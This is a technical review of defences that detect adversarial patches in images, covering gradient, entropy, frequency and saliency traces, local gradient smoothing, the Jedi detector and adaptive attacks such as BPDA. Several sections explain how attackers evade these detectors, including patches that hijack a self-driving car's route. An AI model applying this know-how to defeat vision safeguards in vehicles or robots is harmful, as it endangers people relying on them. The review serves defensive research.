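# Detecting adversarial patches from image gradients, entropy, frequency content and saliency

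## Adversarial patches and the traces they leave

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that can take any pixel values and that an attacker has optimised to make a vision model err. The attacker can print the patch and stick it on a wall, a road sign or a jacket, or paste it into a digital file, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Patches are usually easy to see, so the attacker relies on nobody looking. In the older kind of adversarial example, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice.

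The first universal patches fooled image classifiers, models that give one label to a whole picture. Later attacks also target object detectors, models that draw a box round each thing they recognise. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, stickers and printed clothing that mislead detectors of traffic signs, people and vehicles. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack "hiding" if it keeps a real person from getting a box, and "appearing" if it produces a box round something that is not there. A patch detector, unlike an object detector, is a defender's program that looks for the patch.

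Some defences against patches come with a mathematical proof, which holds only for patches within limits that the defender sets beforehand. Empirical patch detectors have no proof and rely on the assumption that optimisation leaves traces on a patch that ordinary scenery lacks. Researchers have looked for steep changes between neighbouring pixels, high entropy, unusual frequency content, and small regions with a disproportionate effect on the model's output. Any of these signals can fail, because ordinary images may also show it or the attacker may be able to remove it without making the patch much weaker.

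### Making a patch

Let x be an image and δ a second image of the same size that holds the patch's pixel values. Let m be a mask, with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the patch pixel takes its place. The patch replaces what was there, so its values do not have to stay close to anything. On a colour image of 299×299 pixels, a 42×42 patch covers about 2 percent of the area and gives the attacker 5,292 numbers to choose (1,764 pixels in three colour channels), each anywhere between its minimum and its maximum.

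An attacker with access to the model chooses the patch's pixels by computing how the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, adjusting all the pixels a little in the direction that helps the attack, and repeating, often thousands of times. Attacks differ mainly in what they average over during this process.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a patch that works on any scene. They wrote A(p, x, l, t) for the operation that takes a patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result onto image x at location l. Their patch solves

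p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and E is the average over random training images x, random transformations t and random locations l. In practice each step of the optimisation draws a new photograph, a new spot and a new rotation and scale, so the patch improves only in ways that survive all this variation. The method is a variant of expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had introduced to make objects that fool a model from many viewpoints. A patch that works on many different images is a universal patch.

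The best-known adversarial patch pushes classifiers towards the label "toaster". Brown and colleagues trained one version jointly on five classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained another on four of the classifiers and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places on 400 test images. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, did far worse than the optimised patches, so the effect is more than the model recognising a small toaster. They also printed a patch and put it on a table beside a banana. One of the classifiers labelled the scene "banana" with 97 percent confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99 percent confidence afterwards.

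Making a patch universal requires making it larger. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, put the required area at about a tenth of the image for success in roughly 90 percent of tests, and at about 35 percent if the attacker also disguises the patch. Brown and colleagues made some of their disguised patches by limiting how far each pixel could differ from a chosen starting picture. These patches were forerunners of the naturalistic patch, which is constrained to look like an ordinary picture, such as an animal or a flower.

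LaVAN, short for Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise, began from the other end. Karmon and colleagues kept the masking formula and dropped the average. They optimised each patch for one image and one location, with a loss in two parts:

maximise M(target | x′) − M(source | x′)

Here M is the model's raw score for a label, before conversion to a probability. The target is the label the attacker wants, and the source is the label the model gives at the start. The patch has to move the model's answer towards the target and away from the source. With 42×42 patches placed near the corners, clear of the main object, about three in four attempts made the Inception v3 classifier give the target label with at least 90 percent confidence. Those patches could take values outside the range that a screen or printer can reproduce, which made the attack easier.

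These patches were also brittle. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one by a single pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence. The patch failed on another photograph too, unless they moved a broad border of the original image with it.

The same paper has a second, universal version of LaVAN, trained on a random image and location at each step, much like Brown and colleagues' patch. With pixel values limited to those a screen can show, and on 100 images not used in training, these patches made the target the top label in 74.1 percent of cases and raised its confidence to 90 percent or more in 28.3 percent. A defence "tested against LaVAN" may therefore have been tested against either version. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) ran LaVAN across ImageNet, optimising the noise separately for each image at a fixed location. That attack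 requires control over the exact pixels that reach the model, which someone with a sticker does not have.

### Traces in the pixels

Some traces are properties of the image alone, so a program can measure them without knowing which model the attacker meant to fool.

Neither objective above rewards neighbouring pixels for being similar. Each pixel changes according to its own derivative, so the patch tends to look like coloured static with fragments of objects in it. Naseer and colleagues based their defence on the observation that both Brown's patch and LaVAN put high-frequency noise in one area of the image. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) give much the same explanation in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* and add that attempts to make patches less conspicuous have mostly made them weaker.

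Still, roughness is only the default result of an unconstrained search. Attackers often add a total variation term, a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the form that Zheng and colleagues use for universal patches against object detectors, the attacker minimises

E[ loss of the attack ] + λ · TV(δ)

and a larger λ buys a smoother patch. How much attack strength it costs is something to measure case by case.

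The argument for high entropy is different. In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) reason that an ordinary picture is predictable, since a viewer can guess much of one part of a wall or a sky from the part next to it, while a universal patch has to fit everything needed to mislead a model on many pictures into a small area. They also observed that entropy rose during optimisation. That observation is firmer than the argument, which they say needs further theoretical work. The argument's weakness is that the entropy of a window of pixels depends on how evenly the pixels spread over the available grey values, not on how much information the patch conveys to the model. Television static, for example, has close to the highest possible entropy but isn't designed to fool a model.

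All this makes it worth being exact about what each measure picks up. The image gradient at a pixel is

‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

with a and b the horizontal and vertical directions. On a grid of pixels the derivatives become subtractions. A forward difference takes the pixel to the right minus this one, and the pixel below minus this one.

Local entropy is Shannon's formula applied to a small window:

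H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have grey value i. With 256 possible values it runs from 0 bits, for a flat surface, to 8. The formula uses only the counts. Where the pixels sit in the window plays no part, and neither does the distance between one grey value and another.

The Fourier transform gives the spectrum of a window by expressing it as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions, each with its own strength. Long waves carry broad shading, and waves only a few pixels long make up the high-frequency content. A wavelet transform makes a similar split but also shows where in the image each rapid change occurs.

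Three 64×64 greyscale windows, with pixel values from 0 to 255, illustrate how much these measures can differ. The first is a ramp that brightens from left to right in steps of 4. The second is a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. The third is noise in which every pixel takes a random value.

| Window | Entropy | Difference between side-by-side pixels | Gradient, both directions combined | Spectrum |
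|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp in steps of 4 | 6 bits | 4 | 4 | mostly the slowest horizontal waves |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 1 bit | 255 | about 361 | all variation at the highest frequency |
| Uniform noise | nearly 8 bits | about 85 on average | about 130 on average | spread evenly over all frequencies |

The ramp contains 64 grey values in equal numbers, so its entropy is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Nothing changes from top to bottom, so its gradient equals the horizontal step. The checkerboard has two values in equal numbers, so its entropy is 1 bit. It jumps by 255 in both directions, so its gradient is 255 × √2, or about 361. Neighbouring pixels in the noise are independent random values between 0 and 255, which differ by about 85 on average. The noise has slightly less than 8 bits of entropy because 4,096 random pixels almost never spread evenly over 256 values.

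The ramp has six times the checkerboard's entropy but only about one-ninetieth of its gradient. Shuffling the ramp's pixels at random leaves its entropy at exactly 6 bits but raises the average difference between neighbours from 4 to about 85, the same as for noise. Repainting the checkerboard in two almost identical greys, 127 and 128, keeps its entropy at 1 bit and its frequency at the top of the range, but lowers its gradient to 1.4. The gradient also depends on which pixels are subtracted. A central difference compares a pixel's left neighbour with its right one, and on a checkerboard those are always equal, so the steepest of the three windows would get a gradient of zero.

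People sometimes conflate entropy with edges. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) based a detector on edges on the grounds that patches are high-entropy regions with many edges and details. That describes many patches fairly well, and the detector reached an overlap score of over 88 percent on a selection of images containing patches. But an attacker can reduce one trace and keep the other. Smoothing a patch to evade a gradient detector makes it more like the ramp and may leave its entropy high. Using fewer colours to evade an entropy detector makes the patch more like the checkerboard and leaves its edges sharp. Testing a detector against one of these attacks therefore gives little evidence of how it would perform against the other.

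### Traces in the model's response

Other traces appear only when the defender runs the model. The usual tool is a saliency map, which gives every part of the image a value for how strongly it influences the output. In its simplest form, as Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, write it, the map for label j is

Mⱼ(x) = ∂F(x)ⱼ / ∂x

the derivative of the model's output for that label with respect to each pixel. This too often goes by the name "gradient", though it has little to do with the image gradient. A blank wall has an image gradient of zero whatever the model. Its saliency depends entirely on the model.

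Grad-CAM is a coarser kind of map, computed from a late convolutional layer. Such a layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each showing where in the picture the layer responded to one learned feature. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, give the calculation in two steps. For a label with score y, the weight of feature map Aₖ is its average derivative,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

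with Z the number of cells in the grid, and the map itself is

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the label remains. The grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels, and the resulting map shows blobs where the pixel-level map shows speckle.

A patch should arguably stand out on such maps, because a small region has to outweigh the rest of the image. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) develops this argument for networks with small receptive fields, in which each local feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, so the attacker has to drive those few to abnormally high values. Suppose a network adds up the evidence from a 20×20 grid of features, each contributing 1 unit to the true label, and the patch reaches a 4×4 block. The 384 untouched features still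 contribute 384 units, so the 16 corrupted ones must contribute more than 24 each, on average, for the wrong label to win. The argument is weaker for networks with large receptive fields, because the patch then affects features well outside its own area and the attacker can spread the evidence for the wrong label across them.

Brown and colleagues' simpler explanation was that a classifier learns in training to pick the most salient item in a scene, because it can report only one label, and that the patch is much more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues disputed this within weeks. In their tests, the image regions where changes would have done the most to restore the correct label seldom overlapped the patch. A detector that relies on a single saliency map may therefore miss the patch.

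The training objective of a universal patch averages over many images, so the patch has to work on backgrounds the attacker never saw. A defender can test for this property. Ordinary objects can be salient too, as Chou and colleagues point out, and a saliency map of a clean photograph will usually highlight its main subject. But a small piece of that subject seldom determines the model's answer when it is pasted onto other photographs. In the transplant test, the defender therefore cuts out the suspicious region, pastes it onto other images and checks whether the model gives the same answer there.

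The single-image form of LaVAN does not have this weakness. Its objective does not require the patch to work elsewhere, and the patch stops working when moved by one pixel. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming an attacker who knows the model completely but does not know which images it will receive, and who therefore needs a universal patch. That assumption is reasonable for stickers in the street, but much less so for an attacker who can edit the file before it reaches the model.

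All the reasons so far depend on optimisation, but a region can do harm without being optimised. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes attacks on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. An unoptimised picture of a robot gripper cut the robot's success rate to 30.4 percent in one setting and 4.4 percent in another, while an optimised patch left it at 46.8 and 26.0 percent. Such a picture falls outside the definition of an adversarial patch, and there is no particular reason to expect a detector of pixel statistics to flag it. A defence whose detector was trained on runs with the gripper picture raised the success rate to 46.4 and 33.6 percent.

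### What a detector gives out, and how to score it

Papers use "detection" for at least three outputs. The first is a yes-or-no flag for the whole image. The second is a mask of the pixels classified as part of the patch. The third is a cleaned image, in which the defender has smoothed, blanked or repainted the suspicious region before the image goes to the model. Each output has its own evaluation metrics.

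Detectors that flag images are scored on recall, the share of attacked images they flag, and the false positive rate, the share of clean images they wrongly flag. The false positive rate deserves more attention than it tends to get, because attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images contain a patch, a detector with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate flags 95 attacked images and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct.

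The standard score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true patches overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A mask that is the right size for a 50×50 pixel patch but sits 10 pixels too far to the left scores 0.67. Tarchoun and colleagues count a patch as detected when the IoU exceeds 0.5, so their detection rate is stricter than recall. A mask that covers the whole of that patch with an 11-pixel margin on every side scores 0.48 and counts as a miss, even though cleaning the marked area would remove every pixel of the attack.

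IoU can also be averaged over a test set in two ways. One is to take the mean of the scores for each image. The other is to pool the images, dividing the total number of overlapping pixels by the total number of pixels covered by either the patch or the prediction. Suppose a detector finds 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels of a large patch in one image, misses a 400-pixel patch in a second image completely, and marks nothing else. The mean over images is 0.45, while the pooled score is 0.87. Zheng and colleagues report both because a gap between them shows whether a method does better on large patches or tends to mark background as patch.

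A defence that cleans images is scored by how well the model performs on the cleaned images. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model classifies correctly after the defence has acted. It doesn't separately measure the damage a defence does, so Tarchoun and colleagues add two figures. The recovery rate is the share of successful attacks that the defence undoes. The rate of lost predictions is the share of correct predictions that the defence makes wrong, among attacked images on which the patch had failed. For object detectors, the usual counterpart of accuracy is average precision, which is higher when the model boxes the real objects and lower when it draws false boxes. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that still work after the defence.

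The defence that locates patches most accurately does not always stop the most attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 11 defences, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Destroying the middle of a patch may be enough to disarm it, while even a near-perfect mask can still leave a gap where the model needs image content.

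### Attackers who know the detector

All of these scores depend on who made the patches. If the attacker didn't know about the detector, a good score shows that current patches happen to carry the trace, but not whether they have to. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch using knowledge of the detector it must pass. Researchers usually assume that this attacker knows a great deal. Chou and colleagues, for example, grant their attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence, including how the defence works.

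The most direct adaptive attack adds the detector's measurement to the loss. The attacker minimises the attack loss plus λ times the trace, just as with total variation, and raises λ until the patch evades detection. This requires a measurement with a usable derivative. The image gradient has one nearly everywhere, but entropy computed from counts of grey values does not, because a small change to a pixel either leaves the counts unchanged or makes them jump. Thresholds have the same problem, since a detector's yes-or-no output is constant on each side of the cut-off. A detector can therefore look robust merely because the attacker's optimiser can't get a usable derivative from it.

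Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the standard way round this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes it for any model step f that has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function g that approximates f, then runs the real f to compute the model's output and uses g in its place only when working backwards through the model to compute the derivatives. The derivatives are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using g to compute the output as well makes the attack many times weaker or stops it from working.

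When the step is a cleaning operation T whose result looks much like its input, as with JPEG compression, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that T does nothing on the way back. For a model F the attacker then uses

∂F(T(x))/∂x ≈ ∂F(z)/∂z, taken at z = T(x)

This works well for operations that change the whole image slightly, but less well for patch defences. A defence that finds the patch and blanks it changes exactly those pixels a lot, and the attacker learns nothing from the shortcut about how to avoid detection. If this version of BPDA fails, that is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. A more determined attacker would replace the detector's hard threshold with a smooth curve, or penalise the trace directly.

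A patch must also fool the model, not just get past the detector. A flat grey square passes every pixel test but doesn't cause the model to err. The relevant measure is how often patches that get past the detector still cause errors, compared with patches made without regard to the detector.

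## Image gradients: local gradient smoothing

The best-known defence based on image gradients is local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues proposed in 2018. It finds areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply throughout and darkens them before the image reaches the model. It needs no training or access to the classifier. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, it stopped most attacks, including an adaptive one. Two years later, a different adaptive attack cut the accuracy of the same classifier with this defence to between 3 and 14 percent.

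### From pixel differences to a darkened region

The defence first computes the gradient magnitude at every pixel. It then rescales these values to the image's own range:

g = (‖∇x‖ − min ‖∇x‖) / (max ‖∇x‖ − min ‖∇x‖)

The flattest spot in the picture gets a score of 0 and the steepest gets 1. The purpose of this rescaling is to keep the scores the same if a camera doubles the contrast of the whole picture.

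The simplest defence, darkening every pixel in proportion to g, makes the classifier less accurate on clean images because the outlines of ordinary objects are steep too. Naseer and colleagues therefore look for areas where g is high overall. They cover the map of g with 15×15-pixel windows that overlap by 5 pixels, and take the mean of g in each. They keep the values in windows with a mean above 0.1 and set the others to zero, which leaves those pixels of the image unchanged.

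Averaging over a window works because an ordinary edge is thin. If a vertical border between black and white crosses an otherwise flat window, forward differences give 1 at one pixel in each of the 15 rows and 0 elsewhere. The mean is then 15/225, or 0.067, and the defence leaves the window unchanged. Two such borders in one window give 0.133, and the defence darkens both. Railings, small print and foliage can therefore trigger the defence without an attack. A 42×42 patch contains between four and nine complete windows, depending on its position on the grid, so a patch that is rough throughout can't escape detection by lying across window boundaries.

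The last step multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λḡ)

Here ḡ is the map of g after the window test, and λ sets the strength. The defence clips λḡ at 1. At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting in the 2018 tests, a flagged pixel with g = 0.3 keeps 1 − 0.69 = 31 percent of its value, so a brightness of 200 becomes 62. Any flagged pixel with g above 1/2.3, or about 0.43, turns black. The name is a little misleading, because the method doesn't average pixels with their neighbours, and a flagged patch comes out dark and speckled rather than blurred.

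### A score that depends on the steepest edge

Because of the rescaling, whether the defence darkens a patch depends on the rest of the image. If the image's gradients range from 0 to 200 grey levels, a patch with a mean gradient of 30 scores 0.15, and the defence darkens it. Adding a single spot anywhere in the image where black meets white both horizontally and vertically raises the maximum to about 360. The same patch then scores 0.083, and the defence leaves it unchanged.

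An attacker could also raise the maximum gradient without relying on the background, by including a handful of very steep pixels in the patch. These would add only one or two hundredths to the mean of their own window. With the maximum at 360, a window can have a mean gradient of up to 36 levels without exceeding the threshold of 0.1. Uniform random noise averages about 130, so an attacker who starts from noise has to cut its roughness to a little over a quarter. Narrowly exceeding the threshold does little damage to the patch, since a flagged pixel with g = 0.1 still keeps 77 percent of its brightness.

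Low-contrast scenes have the opposite problem. On a foggy road where the steepest edge is only 60 levels, gravel with a mean gradient of 8 scores 0.13, so the defence darkens it.

### Attackers who ignore the defence

The main test in 2018 used the Inception v3 classifier and all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Naseer and colleagues ran the single-image form of LaVAN for up to 1,000 steps per image, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label. They placed the patches near the border, where they were least likely to cover the main object. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

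| Defence | No patch | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 55.7 |
| λ = 1.9 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| λ = 2.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |

At the strongest setting, accuracy under a 42×42 patch rose from 11.0 to 70.9 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6 to 71.1 percent, so the patch made almost no difference with the defence on. Raising λ from 1.5 to 2.3 lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points and raised it against the largest patches by nearly 14. Filters applied uniformly to the whole image, such as JPEG compression, did worse.

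The defence also raised accuracy from zero to 90.5 percent against Brown and colleagues' universal patch, on 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled "toaster" with at least 90 percent confidence. These images were probably easier than average, because the classifier's accuracy with the defence is 71.1 percent on clean images in general.

All of these figures measure robust accuracy, not how often the flagged windows landed on the patch or how many clean images had flagged windows. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4.6 points, so at least 4.6% of them must have had flagged windows, but the defence may have darkened many more without changing the predicted label.

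Local gradient smoothing has worked reasonably well against attackers who don't account for it. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested it on patches that hide people from object detectors. Averaged over 11 detectors, it raised average precision for people from 30.7 to 71.6 percent. It ranked fourth of the nine empirical defences, ahead of several that rely on trained networks, but its worst-case average precision was only 29.6 percent.

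### Two adaptive tests with opposite results

Naseer and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that combined LaVAN with BPDA, in the simple form that ignores the defence on the backward pass. They used 42×42 patches on 1,000 random images, with the target label and location fixed in advance. The attack succeeded 88 percent of the time on the undefended classifier and 18 percent of the time on the defended one. They concluded that their method was by far the most resistant to BPDA of those they compared, and explained that the defence pushes the patch's noise close to zero, which leaves the attacker little to exploit.

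Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They used the same classifier and first reproduced the defence's good results against an attacker unaware of it. They attacked with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which at each step moves every patch pixel up or down by the same small amount, depending on the sign of its derivative. When the attack ignored the defence, accuracy stayed at 78 percent with 42×42 patches, 75 percent with 52×52 and 71 percent with 60×60. When they accounted for the smoothing step in computing the derivatives, accuracy fell to 14, 5 and 3 percent.

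The two tests differed in their treatment of the backward pass, their criterion for success and, slightly, the position of the patch. The difference in the backward pass matters most.

Consider a flagged pixel with brightness 200 whose right-hand neighbour has brightness 140. To keep the sums short, count only the difference between these two, and let the steepest edge in the image measure 200. The difference is 60, so g = 0.3, and at λ = 2.3 the pixel comes out at 62. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to receive a brighter pixel here. Pretending that the defence does nothing, the attacker raises the pixel to 210. Now the difference is 70, g is 0.35, the pixel keeps only 19.5 percent of its value, and it comes out at 41. It got darker. The true derivative of the output is

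dT/dx = 1 − λg − λx/M = 1 − 0.69 − 2.3 ≈ −2

where M is the steepest edge. The part 1 − λg is the share of brightness the pixel keeps, and λx/M is the loss from making it stand out more. The stand-in uses +1 instead of −2, which has the wrong sign. An attacker with the right derivative lowers the pixel to 190. The difference shrinks to 50 and the output rises to 81.

The stand-in is also wrong for pixels that the defence has turned black. A small change to such a pixel usually has no effect on what the classifier receives, but the stand-in treats the pixel as fully visible. Changing one pixel also alters the gradient, and so the brightness, of the pixel beside it. The stand-in omits this effect because it models the defence as doing nothing, and the omission is a third source of error.

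All of this was predictable in 2018, since the do-nothing stand-in suits only steps that change the image slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also points out that ordinary derivatives through a smooth, differentiable preprocessing step are often enough to get past the defence. Most of local gradient smoothing is differentiable in this sense. The exception is the window test, whose yes-or-no answer has no useful derivative, but Chiang and colleagues found that their attack got enough information from the smoothing step anyway.

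The attacker's goal explains some of the remaining gap. In the BPDA test the classifier had to give one particular wrong label, whereas Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. Their goal is easier because ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog. But the version of their attack that was unaware of the defence had the same goal and still left accuracy at 78 percent. Taking the defence into account lowered accuracy from there to 14 percent.

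Patch position explains even less of the difference. One team put patches near the border and the other put them in the corners. The second team's attacker could choose among the corners, but that is a modest advantage, and the version of the attack that ignored the defense had it too. Neither team ran a targeted attack with correct derivatives, so an attacker who needs one specific label may do worse than the 2020 figures suggest.

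Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, later ran BPDA against the defence on photographs of traffic signs, with patches covering 5 percent of the image. Accuracy with the defence was 77 percent under Brown's patch and 69 percent under LaVAN, compared with 84 and 85 percent when the attacks did not account for the defence. Their patch attacks ran for at most 100 steps, which is few for BPDA. Given the results of the 2020 attack, this looks like another weak attack rather than further evidence of robustness.

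Chiang and colleagues also tested small images, allowing patches anywhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs, a 5×5 patch reduced accuracy to 0.4 percent without the defence. The defence raised this to 22.1 percent against the attack that didn't account for it, but only to 0.5 percent against the one that did. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the defence made the classifiers easier to attack. Under 2×2 patches, the undefended classifiers kept 80.1 percent accuracy, but the defended ones kept only 60.7 percent when the attack accounted for the defence. This is probably because a few pixels with steep gradients beside a pen stroke can make the defence darken the stroke.

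### Smoother patches, or rough patches that survive

The 2020 attack could have worked in two ways. The patches may have become smooth enough for their windows to fall below the threshold, which would mean that an effective patch does not need steep gradients. Or they may have stayed rough, with pixel values that mislead the classifier even after darkening. The difference matters for detection, because a defender who rejects flagged images instead of repairing them would still catch a rough patch.

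Chiang and colleagues report accuracy, which fits both accounts, and give no measurements of the gradients in their patches. Their derivatives do push the patch somewhat towards smoothness. In the example above, the attacker brightened the pixel by bringing it closer to its neighbour. But the attack did not directly reward getting a window under the threshold, and a patch that scores slightly above it keeps most of its brightness. Counting how many of the patch's windows still scored above 0.1 after the attack would show which account is right.

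Later attacks suggest that both things can happen. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, studied optical flow, the task of estimating how each point in a scene moves between two video frames. They used a much harsher version of the defence, with λ = 15, which turned any flagged pixel with g above about 0.07 black. Black pixels give an attacker no derivative, and Scheurer and colleagues attributed most of the lost information to the clipping at zero. To compensate, they added a penalty on the patch's own image gradient to the loss, which gives the optimiser a direction even where the patch is black.

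Some of the resulting patches were smooth, as intended. On FlowNetC, an older network that is especially easy to attack, an ordinary patch changed the predicted motion outside its own area by 73.7 pixels on average with no defence in place, and a patch optimised with the penalty changed it by 50.5. With the defence on, the ordinary patch changed it by 3.8 pixels and the penalised one by 23.4. The penalty therefore made the patch about a third less effective against the undefended network, but about six times as effective against the defended one.

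For newer networks such as RAFT, however, the optimiser produced patches full of fine noise despite the penalty. Scheurer and colleagues traced this to damage the defence does even without an attack. On unattacked street scenes, it blackened details all over the frame and more than doubled RAFT's error, from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels. A very rough patch concentrates the blackening on itself because it contains the steepest edges, so everything else scores lower after rescaling and is spared. The predicted motion then changes over large areas, and some of it becomes more accurate. Because Scheurer's team measures robustness by how much the patch changes the prediction, this still counts as a successful attack.

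They confirmed the explanation with a hand-made checkerboard, not optimised against any network, which changed RAFT's output by 0.19 pixels without the defence and by 1.45 pixels with it. This attack exaggerates the trace instead of removing it, so a detector that only flagged patches would find it easily. But optical flow is a different task, and the setting was much harsher than the one Naseer and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show which route the 2020 patches took.

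Directly removing a patch's sharp gradients seems to work against object detectors. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that an attacker can bypass local gradient smoothing fairly easily by adding a smoothness term to the loss, and that Jedi, which relies on entropy, is harder to bypass. They argue that only some patches have sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and that a patch can be effective without them. Because the attack explicitly rewards smoothness, this is better evidence that sharp gradients are an unreliable sign of a patch than the 2020 result was.

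### Retests from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeats the claim that local gradient smoothing is the defence most resistant to BPDA. It does not mention that Chiang and colleagues broke this defence in 2020.

Two recent tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, provide only limited evidence against local gradient smoothing. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes the defence as relatively weak and unable to remove all of the adversarial noise from patches on vehicles, but it bases this on example images and does not measure the patches' gradients.

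Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tested local gradient smoothing against an attack that hijacks a self-driving car's route. A screen on the back of the vehicle in front switches between patches that steer the car left, right or straight on until it reaches the attacker's chosen destination. On 14 routes with one junction each, the attack succeeded 13 times without the defence and 9 times with it. In four of the five failures with the defence, the car had completed 98 to 99 percent of the attacker's route before drifting off it. Sun and colleagues concluded that their patches still work against local gradient smoothing.

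They ran a different algorithm under the same name. It flags the regions with the steepest gradients, using 3×3 windows and a cut-off at the 98th percentile, then applies a Gaussian blur, whereas the original scales pixel values towards black. The blur has a width (σ) of 0.2 pixels, so a neighbour one pixel away gets a weight of e^(−12.5), or about 4 millionths of the central pixel's, and no pixel changes by as much as a hundredth of a grey level. It is hard to see how that could stop four hijackings, and with only 14 routes the drop may be partly due to chance.

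The patches had not been optimised against the defence either, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether an attacker can remove the gradient trace. After the preprocessing, the patch area still had a gradient 10.3 times that of the surrounding background, which a detector could have used to raise an alarm.

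## Local entropy: the Jedi detector

Smoothing a patch to evade a gradient detector may leave its entropy high. Jedi, a defence that Tarchoun and colleagues published in 2023, looks for high entropy instead. It finds areas whose pixels spread over unusually many values, works out the patch's outline and fills it in from the surrounding pixels. It needs no access to the model it protects. In its developers' tests, Jedi located about nine in ten ordinary patches. It missed more patches when the developers limited their entropy, but these lower-entropy patches hardly fooled the model. This is the main evidence that high entropy is hard to remove without weakening the patch, and it comes from a fairly crude attack.

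### From an entropy map to a mask

Jedi slides a window across the image and computes the Shannon entropy of the pixel values at each position, which gives a heat map. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) computes such a map by discarding colour, sorting the grey values into bins, and applying Shannon's formula to the pixels around each point. The attack in that paper uses the map to find places complicated enough to hide small changes. Patches from 2025 use the same idea and often survive Jedi.

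The window size limits the entropy. An 8×8 window contains 64 pixels, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 64, or 6 bits, even for pure noise. A 50×50 window of noise reaches about 7.9 bits. A threshold in bits therefore only makes sense for one window size, and Tarchoun and colleagues picked theirs by trying different settings.

They also tried fixed thresholds between 5 and about 6.1 bits, and concluded that a value that suits one scene may not suit another. Jedi instead computes a threshold for each image:

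thr = μ_clean + (w_tolerance + w_image) σ_clean

Here μ_clean and σ_clean are the mean and standard deviation of local entropy in clean images from the same dataset or application. The defender sets w_tolerance based on how much risk is acceptable, while w_image depends on the entropy distribution of the image being inspected.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that clean windows average 5.0 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that w_tolerance is 0.5. For a quiet picture with w_image = 0, the threshold is 5.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 5.4 bits. For a busy picture with w_image = 1, it is 5.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 6.2 bits. A patch with 6.5 bits exceeds both thresholds, but one with 6.0 bits exceeds only the first. An attacker who can choose the surroundings therefore benefits from cluttered ones.

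The threshold alone flags far too many clean windows. If their entropy followed a bell curve, about 31 percent of them would exceed 5.4 bits. Many of these windows lie along the edges of objects and form thin, scattered groups. A patch should form a compact blob instead, so Jedi deletes the scattered groups before going further.

The blob usually has holes because some parts of a patch are plainer than others. Jedi fills them with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input in a small layer and expands the result to the original size. The autoencoder takes the incomplete map and returns a complete mask. It has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and is sparse, meaning that a penalty in training keeps most of the neurons inactive most of the time. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks showing the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches.

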